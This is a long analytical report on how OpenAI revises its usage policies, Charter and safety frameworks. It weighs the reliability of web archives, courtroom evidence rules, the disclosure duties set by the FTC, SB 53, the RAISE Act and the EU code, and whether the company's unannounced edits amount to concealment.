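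*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) concluded that at most 38.7% of the replayed pages were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. At least 5% contained a part that provably did not belong there. One capture of the computer science page at the researchers' university, from 14 May 2005, replayed with 26 other parts saved between nine days and 2.1 years later. Combining several archives filled in some missing parts but made the pages less consistent.

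The title suggests a larger problem than the numbers support. The team could not confirm the other four-fifths of the pages, but many of those only lacked an image or a date. The risk is smaller still for a usage policy, because its wording is normally in the main file, which has a single capture time. A style sheet from the wrong year changes how a rule looks but not its wording. The risk grows when a company publishes benchmark scores as a picture, or when a script loads the text from a separate file that the crawler saved on another day.

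### Can anyone alter an old capture?

Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host, apologised in December 2017 for blog posts she had written about a decade earlier. The following April she claimed that someone had tampered with the blog or its archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that the denial would have been stronger if an independent service had been checking the captures all along.

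Reid's claim was conceivable in principle. In 2017 *Rewriting History*, by Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, showed that an outsider could sometimes change what people saw when they opened an old capture, without altering the Internet Archive's database. The researchers did this to a 2011 capture of the Reuters website by buying an unowned domain that the capture still depended on, and they switched the demonstration off once it had worked. In most cases only the owner of a particular domain could make such a change. The researchers warned the Internet Archive before publishing, and it fixed much of the problem. It also added a feature that shows how far each part's capture time differs from the page's.

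The domain's owner is the party to worry about when checking for silent edits. Kirchner and colleagues found that some site owners could keep control over captures of their own pages long after an archive had stored them, which let them "unsay" things. All eight archives had this weakness, the one that lets a site recognise the crawler, or both. A company that used such a method would be taking a large risk to hide an awkward sentence, since an expert could find the manipulation in the stored code. Still, one archive's capture of a company's page is not quite independent of the company.

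A change in the hash of a replayed page does not prove that the archived capture was tampered with. Aturban and colleagues opened 16,627 captures from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days and computed a hash of the complete page every time. An unchanged page should always give the same hash, but 88.45% of the captures gave more than one, and about a sixth of those gave a different hash every time. The causes were mostly harmless. Archives add banners with changing information, scripts behave differently from one visit to the next, and the replay software may pick a different copy of an image once the crawler has saved a new one.

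The digest that the Internet Archive lists for each capture avoids this problem because the Archive's software computes it from the stored file. But the Archive supplies both the digest and the file, and an intruder who could change one might change the other. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing each capture's hash record in several independent archives, so that an intruder would have to break into all of them.

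Some archives deserve more trust than others. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) gives the example of a private archive, named Michael's Evil Wayback, whose copy of a NASA page on carbon dioxide changed between July and October 2017. Archives can also vanish or move. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) reports that, at times during the same 14-month exercise, none of the sampled captures from certain archives were available.

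### Captures as evidence in US courts

American courts generally want someone to vouch for a capture before they admit it as evidence. The Internet Archive supplies a standard affidavit, a sworn statement that a printout is a true copy of its records. The party using the printout must still convince the court of what was online and when. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has also let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records, which can remove the need for a live witness.

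Two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York show how testimony can affect whether archived web pages are admitted as evidence. In *Novak v. Tucows* (2009), the court upheld the exclusion of Wayback Machine printouts from a domain name dispute because no one with personal knowledge had testified that they were authentic. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a computer crime case, it approved the use of captures. The Internet Archive's office manager had explained to the jury how the system works and had compared the printouts with the stored records.

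Courts disagree about whether a judge can skip this step by taking judicial notice of a capture, which means accepting a fact as beyond reasonable dispute without proof. Some federal courts have done so. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a dispute over the terms of an online auction, the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the trial judge should not have done so, reasoning that a private archive is not a source whose accuracy is beyond reasonable question.

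All three rulings concern whether a copy is genuine. A publisher that wanted to use an old OpenAI contract page would prove that with an affidavit, but would still have to show that the page applied to the publisher and the date the terms changed.

### The rumour about legal and medical advice

In late October 2025, social media posts claimed that a new OpenAI policy would stop ChatGPT from giving legal and medical advice. The betting platform Kalshi made the claim in a post it later deleted, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* repeated it as fact. Others shared screenshots of supposedly blocked questions, according to Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice*.

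The posts referred to a real clause in the usage policies that took effect on 29 October, but OpenAI had restricted such advice for years. OpenAI's undated copy of an older version already contains a rule on legal advice, along with the risk headings that the company deleted in January 2024. KnowTechie quotes the wording that came next. By 15 June 2026, the date of a stored copy, OpenAI had rewritten the clause again.

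| Version | The rule on professional advice | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | No "tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information", with similar rules on finance and health | All users |
| Until 29 October 2025 | No "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" without a qualified professional | Developers building on OpenAI's models |
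| From 29 October 2025 | No "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without a licensed professional | All users |
| By 15 June 2026 | No "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of that kind without a licensed professional | People who build or offer such tools |

Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, immediately denied the rumour on X, writing that the claims were "not true". He said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. He added that the clause was "not a new change to our terms", as quoted in Techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*.

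The posts confused a rule for users with a change to the product. OpenAI can forbid people to run an unlicensed law practice on ChatGPT and still let ChatGPT explain a lease. Comparing policy pages could not show what the model would answer. To support the claim, someone would have had to ask ChatGPT the same questions many times before and after the supposed change, since its answers vary and one refusal proves little.

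They also mistook the effective date for the date the change became public. The clause was already in the copy printed on 3 October, almost four weeks earlier. In a notice at the top of that copy, OpenAI said it had recently updated the policies and linked to the previous version, so anyone could have compared the two texts in a few minutes. By 7 November the notice no longer appeared in the printed page, and people who looked into the rumour late had to find the older text elsewhere.

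Some of the rebuttals overreached too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* pointed out that OpenAI's changelog recorded no recent change on sensitive topics. That is poor evidence by itself, because the changelog hadn't recorded the end of the military ban either. The archived older version that the article also used was better proof. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* relied on screenshots from March 2025, which it said showed "identical" restrictions. The restrictions were similar, but OpenAI had stopped naming financial advice, added the test of whether the advice requires a licence, and moved the rule from a section for developers into one for everybody.

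That last change was substantive, and both the rumour and most of the denials missed it. Read literally, the October clause could apply to a person who used ChatGPT to write tailored legal advice for a friend, a case the previous version had not addressed. The wording online by June 2026 is aimed at toolmakers again, which suggests that OpenAI either had not intended the wider reading or had come to regret it.

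The clause may have had another purpose. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, called it "just a shift in liability" in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, and doubted that it would be enough to protect OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg asked what it had intended.

### The Charter edit that left no trace

On 23 February 2026 the AI news site Creati.ai reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission on its Charter and "About" pages. A table in the article, *OpenAI's Strategic Pivot* (2026), listed three supposed changes: OpenAI had cut "developed safely" from the mission sentence, replaced "safe and beneficial AGI" with "beneficial AGI", and dropped "safety-conscious" from its pledge to stop competing with a project that came close to AGI first.

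Stored copies contradict all three. The Charter that OpenAI had posted on 16 August 2026 still contains both "safe and beneficial AGI" and "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". The pledge reads the same in copies of Wayback Machine captures of OpenAI's website from 7 November 2022 and 12 January 2023, and in the text saved by ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The supposed old wording of the mission sentence isn't in the Charter as OpenAI published it in 2018, nor in any of the nonprofit's nine tax returns.

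None of the captures dates from February 2026, so they can't rule out that OpenAI cut the words that month and restored them before August, though this is very unlikely. Creati.ai gave no address or date for the archived page it said it had compared, so readers can't repeat the comparison. The August page also still describes the Charter as the product of "the past two years", a phrase that was accurate in 2018 and that OpenAI would probably have updated in a rewrite. A capture from the last week of February would settle the question.

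The mistake most likely came from that month's coverage of the nonprofit's tax return, which no longer included the word "safely". The article seems to have attributed this real change to the Charter instead. The two documents are easy to confuse because they share a mission sentence.

A second version of the error followed in April, when Altman published his five principles. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) treated the post as a new edition of the Charter and said the "stop competing" clause was gone, though the Charter still contained it. The blog had compared two documents at two addresses, and a diff program marks the differences between any two texts, whether or not one replaced the other. The article's summary of the pledge also mentioned only a "value-aligned" project, leaving out "safety-conscious". Readers of both articles could easily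 have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

### What each claim needs

The tracker memo missed the deleted military clause even though both versions were available, so having every copy doesn't prevent careless reading. The table covers the claims that critics and defenders of OpenAI make most often.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| These words were on the page that day | A capture whose own date has been checked, ideally with a second archive or a witness | A screenshot without a link to its source |
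| OpenAI removed them | Complete copies of the same address, in the same regional version, from before and after | A missing capture, or a comparison of two different documents |
| It removed them on a certain day | Two captures close together, or OpenAI's confirmation | The effective date, or the date of a changelog entry |
| It gave no notice | The changelog, blog posts, help pages and customer emails from that period | The edited page alone |
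| Every visitor saw the same text | Copies made in several countries and on several accounts | One capture |
| The rule changed in substance | Both texts in full, including whom each one covers | A search for one phrase, or a count of altered sentences |
| OpenAI made the edit for a certain reason | Its own explanation, internal documents or testimony | Timing |
| ChatGPT or OpenAI now behaves differently | Repeated tests, contracts or records of enforcement | Policy wording |
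| The sentence was never public | OpenAI's own publishing records | The absence of a capture |

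## Does OpenAI announce its changes, and does any law require it to?

OpenAI usually announces changes to its contracts and its rules for users, sometimes weeks ahead, but it often describes them too vaguely for readers to tell which rule changed. It has no regular way of announcing changes to its company, safety and help pages. The law requires notice of changes in only a few areas, mainly safety frameworks for the most powerful models and promises about consumers' data.

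### What notice each document carries

| Document | Advance notice | Record of what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Use | At least 30 days, by email or in the product, if a change would "materially adversely impact" the user | Link to the previous version; a help-page summary in 2024 |
| Privacy policy | Announced before it took effect in 2024 | Help-page summary in 2024 |
| Usage policies | At least 26 days in 2025 and 30 in 2026; alerts for people who sign up | Changelog, link to the previous version, help-page summary |
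| Model Spec | No set period | Dated versions, each with its own address, and a public repository |
| Preparedness Framework | None | Changelog in the 2025 version |
| Frontier Governance Framework | None | Changelog with reasons, promised within 30 days of a material update |
| Company, safety and help pages | None | Nothing regular; help pages show the time since the last update |

The Model Spec has the best public record of changes. OpenAI keeps the source text on GitHub, a site that stores past versions of files, so outsiders can compare two editions without a web archive. OpenAI could publish its usage policies the same way with almost no extra work.

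The Terms of Use let customers opt out of a change to the arbitration rules within 30 days after it takes effect, and the arbitration terms they last accepted then continue to apply. Customers who object to any other change have to stop using the service. The current terms give 1 January 2026 as both the publication date and the effective date. Either OpenAI thought that none of the changes would hurt users, or it had sent the required notice weeks before that date.

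In January 2024, the month it dropped the military ban, OpenAI properly described changes to two other policies. Its help page *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates* lists three changes to the terms and two to the privacy policy, which took effect on 31 January. In the questions and answers below the list, OpenAI explains that it had replaced ADR Services with National Arbitration and Mediation as the company that runs its arbitrations.

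OpenAI gave customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK a longer summary, arranged by section of the contract. OpenAI told them, for example, that an Irish company would now provide the service to residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and that consumers in the area had a two-week cooling-off period after a purchase. European consumer law probably explains the extra detail. OpenAI's changelog entry for the usage policies that month was a single sentence.

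### The changelog, entry by entry

By October 2025 the changelog of the usage policies had 13 entries, the first from February 2021. The table shortens OpenAI's wording.

| Date | OpenAI's description | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb 2021 | Clarified that tweet and Instagram generators are not allowed | The rule |
| 12 Mar 2021 | Added case-by-case requirements; small edits | That requirements are new, but not which |
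| 4 Aug 2021 | Added information on code generation | The topic |
| 15 Nov 2021 | Added content guidelines; changed the lists of approved and disallowed uses; renamed the document | Where to look for changes |
| 19 Jan 2022 | Simplified the guidelines on copywriting and articles | The topic |
| 9 Mar 2022 | "Refactored" the document into "App Review" | The new structure |
| 7 Jun 2022 | "Refactored" it into categories of applications | The new structure |
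| 25 Oct 2022 | Developers need not wait for approval after submitting an app; updated safety advice | The rule on approval |
| 9 Nov 2022 | Developers need not register apps; OpenAI will monitor for violations | The rule and what replaced it |
| 15 Feb 2023 | Merged two policies; more specific guidance on high-risk industries | The new structure and a topic |
| 10 Jan 2024 | "Clearer" and more "service-specific" | OpenAI's opinion of the new text |
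| 29 Jan 2025 | Clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" | The topic, but not which laws |
| 29 Oct 2025 | One set of policies for all products | The new structure |

OpenAI specified which rule changed and how in only three of the 13 entries. It wrote all three before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the main readers were developers who needed to know whether they could release an app. It also updated the log more often then, adding nine entries in less than two years and only four in the three years that followed.

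Two of the three informative entries announced looser rules. In autumn 2022 OpenAI told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval or register their apps, so it was willing to log a relaxation when this was good news for the log's readers. The end of the military ban also benefited customers but was bad news for many other people, and the entry did not mention it.

In the entry of November 2021, OpenAI disclosed that its list of disallowed uses had changed, without describing any particular rule. A similar entry in January 2024 would have been enough to alert readers to compare the old and new lists of bans.

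OpenAI does not seem to have rewritten the log afterwards. A copy of the February 2023 policies from OpenAI has the log's first ten entries, which match the current page except for punctuation and one slash that became "and".

The entry of 21 October 2026 is the most informative since 2022. It names five subjects and gives the effective date. But OpenAI writes that it has "clarified" three of them, when some of the changes are additions. The October 2025 policies had no section on training other AI models, although the Terms of Use already barred customers from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. In the new section, OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models to write training tasks, grade answers or filter data for a model meant as a substitute for its own, even if someone else does the training. A customer who grades another model's answers with ChatGPT could therefore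 be breaking a rule that the earlier wording did not clearly contain.

The second "clarified" subject is high-stakes uses. The old policies barred customers from automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The new ones bar automating high-stakes "actions", which include transactions and submissions. This matters for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, because an agent can file a form or make a payment without making a decision that the old rule clearly covered.

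### Changes missing from the log

OpenAI has also made a substantive change to its usage policies without adding a changelog entry. Some time between late October 2025 and mid-June 2026, it narrowed the rule on professional advice to cover only people who build or offer AI tools.

ConductAtlas's records show only cosmetic changes to the usage policies from 11 May 2026 to late July, so OpenAI probably narrowed the rule before 11 May. It may have told people who had signed up for alerts, but someone who relied on the changelog would have missed the edit.

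The log may also be missing an earlier addition. The copy of the February 2023 policies bans activity with a "high risk of physical harm" but gives no examples, whereas The Intercept quoted "military and warfare" as an example that May. The log has no entry between those dates. Whoever copied the page may have lost the examples, perhaps because readers had to click to see them. If not, OpenAI both added and later removed the military ban without announcing it. A capture from late February 2023 could show which happened.

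### What the Databricks copy shows

The Databricks copy, printed on 3 October 2025, already had the changelog entry for 29 October. The print date comes from someone's computer, whose clock could have been wrong, but it is consistent with the page's notice that OpenAI had "recently updated" the policies.

The changelog in this case gives the date the new rules took effect but not the date OpenAI posted them. Someone looking for the old rules might open an archived copy from mid-October, find the new ones, and mistakenly accuse OpenAI of changing the page earlier than it admitted. Posting early helped customers by giving them almost four weeks to adapt.

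In October 2026 OpenAI used the posting date instead and gave the effective date inside the entry. This is clearer, but the log now mixes two kinds of date, and readers can't tell from the page which kind the older entries use.

The notice on the October 2025 page also linked to a summary and to the previous version, whose address ends in "revisions/1". This suggests that OpenAI now numbers and keeps the texts it replaces, so readers don't have to rely on a web crawler having saved them. If the January 2024 page had carried such a link, anybody could have discovered that the military ban had been removed, even if they had never seen the old policy before.

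OpenAI hosts the old text that the link leads to and decides what counts as a version, so an edit it never logged, such as the one to the advice rule, may fall between two saved versions. OpenAI had also dropped the link from the first page by 7 November 2025, though the 2026 page has it again, beside the effective date.

OpenAI put its October 2026 summary at the same help-page address as its 2025 summary, replacing the earlier text without notice. The link in the Databricks copy now leads to OpenAI's account of a different revision. An archived copy of the help page may be the only remaining public record of what OpenAI told its customers about the 2025 changes at the time.

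OpenAI's *Subscribe to receive policy update notifications* form asks for a name, an email address and a company, and covers only the usage policies. The notification emails would be valuable evidence, since each is dated and OpenAI can't edit it afterwards.

### The FTC's warning on quietly changed terms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. The FTC's blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warns in its title that "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive". Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, dates the post to 13 February, a month after The Intercept reported that OpenAI had ended its ban on military use.

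The text concerns promises about data, though its title sounds as though it covers any silent edit. FTC staff describe a company that collects people's data under one set of privacy commitments, then adopts looser ones through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". One of their two examples is Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products and changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with third parties. The FTC charged it about twenty years ago. The other is a genetic testing company, against which the FTC made a similar allegation in 2023. In both cases, according to the FTC, the company neither notified customers nor got their consent.

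The post is a warning about how the agency reads existing law; it creates no new duty. For OpenAI, it is relevant to the privacy policy and the parts of the Terms of Use about users' content. OpenAI currently lets users opt out of having their content used to train its models. If it silently removed that option and trained on conversations held under the old terms, it would be doing what the FTC staff describe.

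This warning does not cover most of the OpenAI edits that drew attention, because the military ban, the mission statement and the Preparedness Framework were not promises about customers' data. Consumer protection law is more relevant to the assurance on the shopping help page, because a false claim about how ChatGPT chooses products could mislead buyers. But the offence would be publishing the claim while it was untrue, and removing it would end the deception.

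### California and New York on safety frameworks

California's law comes much closer to banning silent edits, but only for one kind of document. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

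SB 53 would have been relevant to the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, had the law existed then. OpenAI published the full text and gave reasons for many changes, but none for dropping the general requirement to test fine-tuned models. A critic could have argued that this was a material modification without a justification. OpenAI could have answered that it wasn't material, a term the law doesn't define. A court would have had to decide, and only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

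SB 53 also doesn't require a company to mark what it changed, keep the old version online, or give notice beforehand. On a literal reading, a company could work under a looser rule for up to 30 days before the public saw it. The law is stricter about redactions. A company that redacts part of a published framework, for instance to protect trade secrets, has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

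It is also unclear how many of OpenAI's documents the duty covers. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet this duty, and its promise of a changelog within 30 days matches the deadline in the law. But the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too. If it does, OpenAI will have to give a justification when it publishes the rewrite it announced in August 2026. The delay in publishing the rewrite is not itself a breach, because the 30 days start when a company modifies its framework.

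SB 53 indirectly affects a few other texts. It bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule applies wherever the statements appear, so it could cover a launch post or the general safety page. With each new model, companies must also publish the general restrictions on its use. This creates another dated record of some usage rules, but a company that later changes the rules has no duty to announce it.

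The law does not cover the mission statement, the Charter, the Model Spec, help pages, customer contracts, or benchmark scores unrelated to catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, its disclosure and enforcement rules also did not cover the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. This is partly because most categories of "critical safety incident" in the law require death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI revealed the breach itself, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law.

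New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the rule on modifications, with the same 30-day deadline and requirement to publish a justification. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

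New York's law could eventually do more for people who track edits. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and it mentions the option of requiring companies to send the office their frameworks. Under such a rule, the state would hold copies that the companies couldn't alter. The office has no such rule yet, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

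### The EU code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following the EU AI Office's optional *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. OpenAI has signed the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

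The code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risk. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, signatories must write a safety framework, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. For each update, they must provide a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. The American laws are less specific, requiring a reason but not a list of changes.

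However, the AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI could therefore explain an edit fully to the AI Office without the public learning of it. OpenAI does publish its Frontier Governance Framework and has promised to publish the changelog too, so it has committed to more openness than the code requires.

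The chapter doesn't cover OpenAI's usage policies, mission statement, launch posts or help pages. For those, outsiders have only OpenAI's commitments, such as Altman's promise in April 2026 to be transparent about changes to the company's operating principles.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerns whether OpenAI followed its framework, not whether it edited it. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first model to get that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports The Midas Project's allegation that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for such a model against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before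 the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". It said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were needed only if a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that OpenAI's own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

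The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the defence that the wording was ambiguous. He said he had read the documents and wrote, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

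If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI settled its meaning in a separate report on one model and left the framework unchanged, so someone comparing versions of the framework would have found no difference. OpenAI can call this an interpretation, which SB 53 doesn't require it to justify. But if the critics are right about what the text originally meant, the report in effect removed a requirement, and someone reading only the framework would expect safeguards that OpenAI no longer considered necessary. No court is known to have decided whether a company can modify its framework this way, or whether the 30-day duty then applies.

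The office of California's attorney general told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune revised Nolan's article on the day it appeared, making OpenAI's denial more prominent and changing the headline. It listed these changes and the reasons for them at the end of the article. OpenAI disclosed less about its changes to the Astra scores.

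Florida and California have since sued OpenAI, and public accounts of both suits also focus on its conduct. Florida's attorney general alleged on 1 June 2026 that OpenAI and Altman had used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). No regulator is known to have penalised OpenAI for how it edited a page, though it did rewrite its Business Hub terms within hours under pressure from a reporter.

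Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He pointed out that the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed passage before the release and published its reason within 30 days. Critics would probably have attacked the change as a retreat, but would have had a much weaker case that OpenAI had broken the law.

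## Is the pattern concealment, routine editing or selective reporting?

No law required OpenAI to announce most of the edits that made the news, so its silence about them may or may not be evidence of concealment. If OpenAI has been concealing retreats, it would tend to announce the changes that please readers and leave out the ones that don't. If the edits are routine, most should be trivial, the rest should show no consistent direction, and whether OpenAI announced a change should depend more on which page it edited than on what it changed.

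Journalists and watchdogs look for deletions that make a story, so the edits they report would look damaging even if they were a small and unrepresentative share of the total. Such selective reporting could happen whether or not OpenAI conceals anything, so it would explain the coverage but not OpenAI's conduct.

### How often does an edit change a promise?

Interpreting the headlines requires knowing how often an ordinary edit changes something that matters. The tracker ConductAtlas has the fullest public record for 2026. Between March and 24 October, it stored 166 versions of OpenAI's documents, though its figures for the individual documents add up to only 157. Excluding the first version of each document, the software found a difference about 141 times. ConductAtlas counts ten of these, or 7%, as changes.

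| Document | Stored versions | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy policy | 20 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Service terms | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Usage policies (two listings) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Business terms | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terms of use (general and EU) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety page | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 system cards | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier Governance Framework | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
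| Six other documents | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 157 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

All five changes to the service terms, OpenAI's rules for particular products, added terms for products or features. They cover downloadable software and a website builder, a learning platform, financial services, AI agents, and a tool that generates speech from text. OpenAI made users responsible for what their agents do, which burdens customers but doesn't withdraw anything it had promised them. The only change rated "high" tightened the rules by requiring users of the speech tool to obtain express consent.

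The commitments that changed were in the privacy policy. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI used to state there that it did not engage in "targeted advertising". On 1 May the tracker recorded a change that allowed OpenAI to share limited personal data with marketing partners for that purpose, subject to users' choices. The next day it recorded a new statement in users' favour, that OpenAI does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about them. The other three changes gave logged-out users another way to opt out, explained how ads work, and disclosed that OpenAI collects the ad history and interests of people on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI could have started collecting that data recently, or it could have been collecting it already without disclosing it.

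Two of the ten clearly changed a commitment, one in each direction. ConductAtlas left other differences out of its count, and none of the 15 that have descriptions changed a commitment. Seven were language menus appearing or disappearing, and most of the rest involved punctuation, link labels or lists of publications. The 15 include the reported removal of three sentences about safety testing from OpenAI's safety page on 24 May. ConductAtlas recorded similar sentences returning on 28 May and reported them missing again on 2 June. The June report was caused by an error in its software, so the May one probably was too.

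If the unread differences resemble the ones that have been read, one or two in a hundred changed a commitment, but they may not be similar. ConductAtlas does not describe five sentences that OpenAI changed in its business terms in June, and its software dismissed a 10 March difference that affected 73 sentences of the privacy policy.

### What the tracker gets wrong

Many of the 141 differences were not edits by OpenAI, so the share of real edits that matter must be higher than one or two in a hundred. The system cards and the Frontier Governance Framework account for 72 of the 157 versions, and the differences recorded there are mostly links to related articles. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) describes one of them as "routine curation". On 8 October ConductAtlas withdrew a record about the framework after new software found the same text in both captures, and called the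 supposed change "an artifact of how we read the page". It withdrew a record about the GPT-5.5 system card for the same reason.

In the tracker's record, the privacy policy seemed to change eight times between 5 May and 9 July, alternately shrinking and growing, usually by four or five sentences. OpenAI probably did not cut and restore a passage that often. More likely, its website served two versions, perhaps for different regions, and the tracker received one or the other. When the text shrank on 27 May, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed language about advertisers' data and rated the change "Medium", but the same entry now reads "No material change detected".

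ConductAtlas based its 12 June post, "OpenAI Changed Its Privacy Policy 4 Times in One Week", on those swings, but the version history now lists no material change for 7, 8 or 9 June. The changes it reported probably came from a fault in how the tracker read the page, so the post is not reliable evidence of concealment.

The counts and ratings are also unstable. In May, ConductAtlas' *Policy Update Mechanism* listed 11 documented changes by OpenAI in the previous 30 days, but in October it listed only 10 for all time. In early October, ConductAtlas rated the service-terms edit of 2 June medium and that of 13 June low. It later swapped the two ratings, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* (2026) rates the 2 June edit low. However, ConductAtlas logs its corrections and keeps the old wording of its summaries, so readers can see how its judgement changed. They can't trace changes this way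 on most of OpenAI's pages.

The tracker's business depends on edits seeming important, because it sells alerts and advertises them with the line "Companies change their terms without announcing it." It follows only 17 documents, a small part of what OpenAI publishes. It doesn't follow the separate terms for ad credits, merchants' product feeds and the ChatGPT wallet, which OpenAI lists under *Terms & policies*. Its count also omits the usage-policy revision that OpenAI announced on 21 October, possibly because OpenAI first posted the new text at another address.

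### What makes the news

Almost all the edits that drew headlines fall outside ConductAtlas's coverage. The base rate covers only dated legal documents, where OpenAI has most reason to be careful, so it doesn't measure what share of edits to OpenAI's other pages matter.

Selection affects the tally even within these ten changes. By default, ConductAtlas's drift analysis shows only changes of high or medium severity, of which it rates two as negative for consumers, four as neutral and none as positive. This leaves out the two changes it rated positive, the statement on sensitive data and the extra way to opt out, because it rated the severity of both as "Low". Across all ten changes, two are negative, two positive and six neutral.

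Reporters are similarly selective, because "OpenAI adds a second way to opt out" is a weak headline. The company's expanded whistleblower policy got a careful reading mainly from AIWI, the group that had asked for it. A tightened rule can make news if people mistake it for something worse, as they did with the October 2025 rule on professional advice. Particle's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that journalists who tested ChatGPT after that misreading spread found that it still drafted legal documents.

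Selective reporting makes OpenAI's record look more one-sided than it is, but the reported edits still happened. OpenAI did remove its ban on military use in January 2024, even if its later edits include routine changes to language menus.

### Does OpenAI announce good news more readily than bad?

OpenAI announced several of its least popular changes, which is evidence against concealment, because a company trying to hide its retreats would have hidden these first. It told readers that it had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model, and, in July 2026, that it did not rule out work on offensive military operations.

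In one pair of edits to its privacy policy, OpenAI announced the unfavourable change more clearly than the favourable one. According to The Keyword, which covers the marketing industry, OpenAI put the date 30 April on the version that formally disclosed its sharing of data for advertising. The tracker first detected the favourable statement on sensitive data two days later, but OpenAI didn't put a new date on the policy until 18 May. One pair of edits proves little, and readers could not have learned from a date alone that OpenAI had removed its old assurance about targeted advertising.

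The case for concealment is stronger for the notices that OpenAI did write. They left out the end of the military ban, the cut in fine-tuning tests and the new exceptions for partners. The omitted changes were more often ones that OpenAI's critics would have objected to, though some were not, such as a stricter threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and a narrower rule on professional advice. This looks more like a company choosing which parts of a revision to publicize than one hiding revisions altogether.

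### Timing

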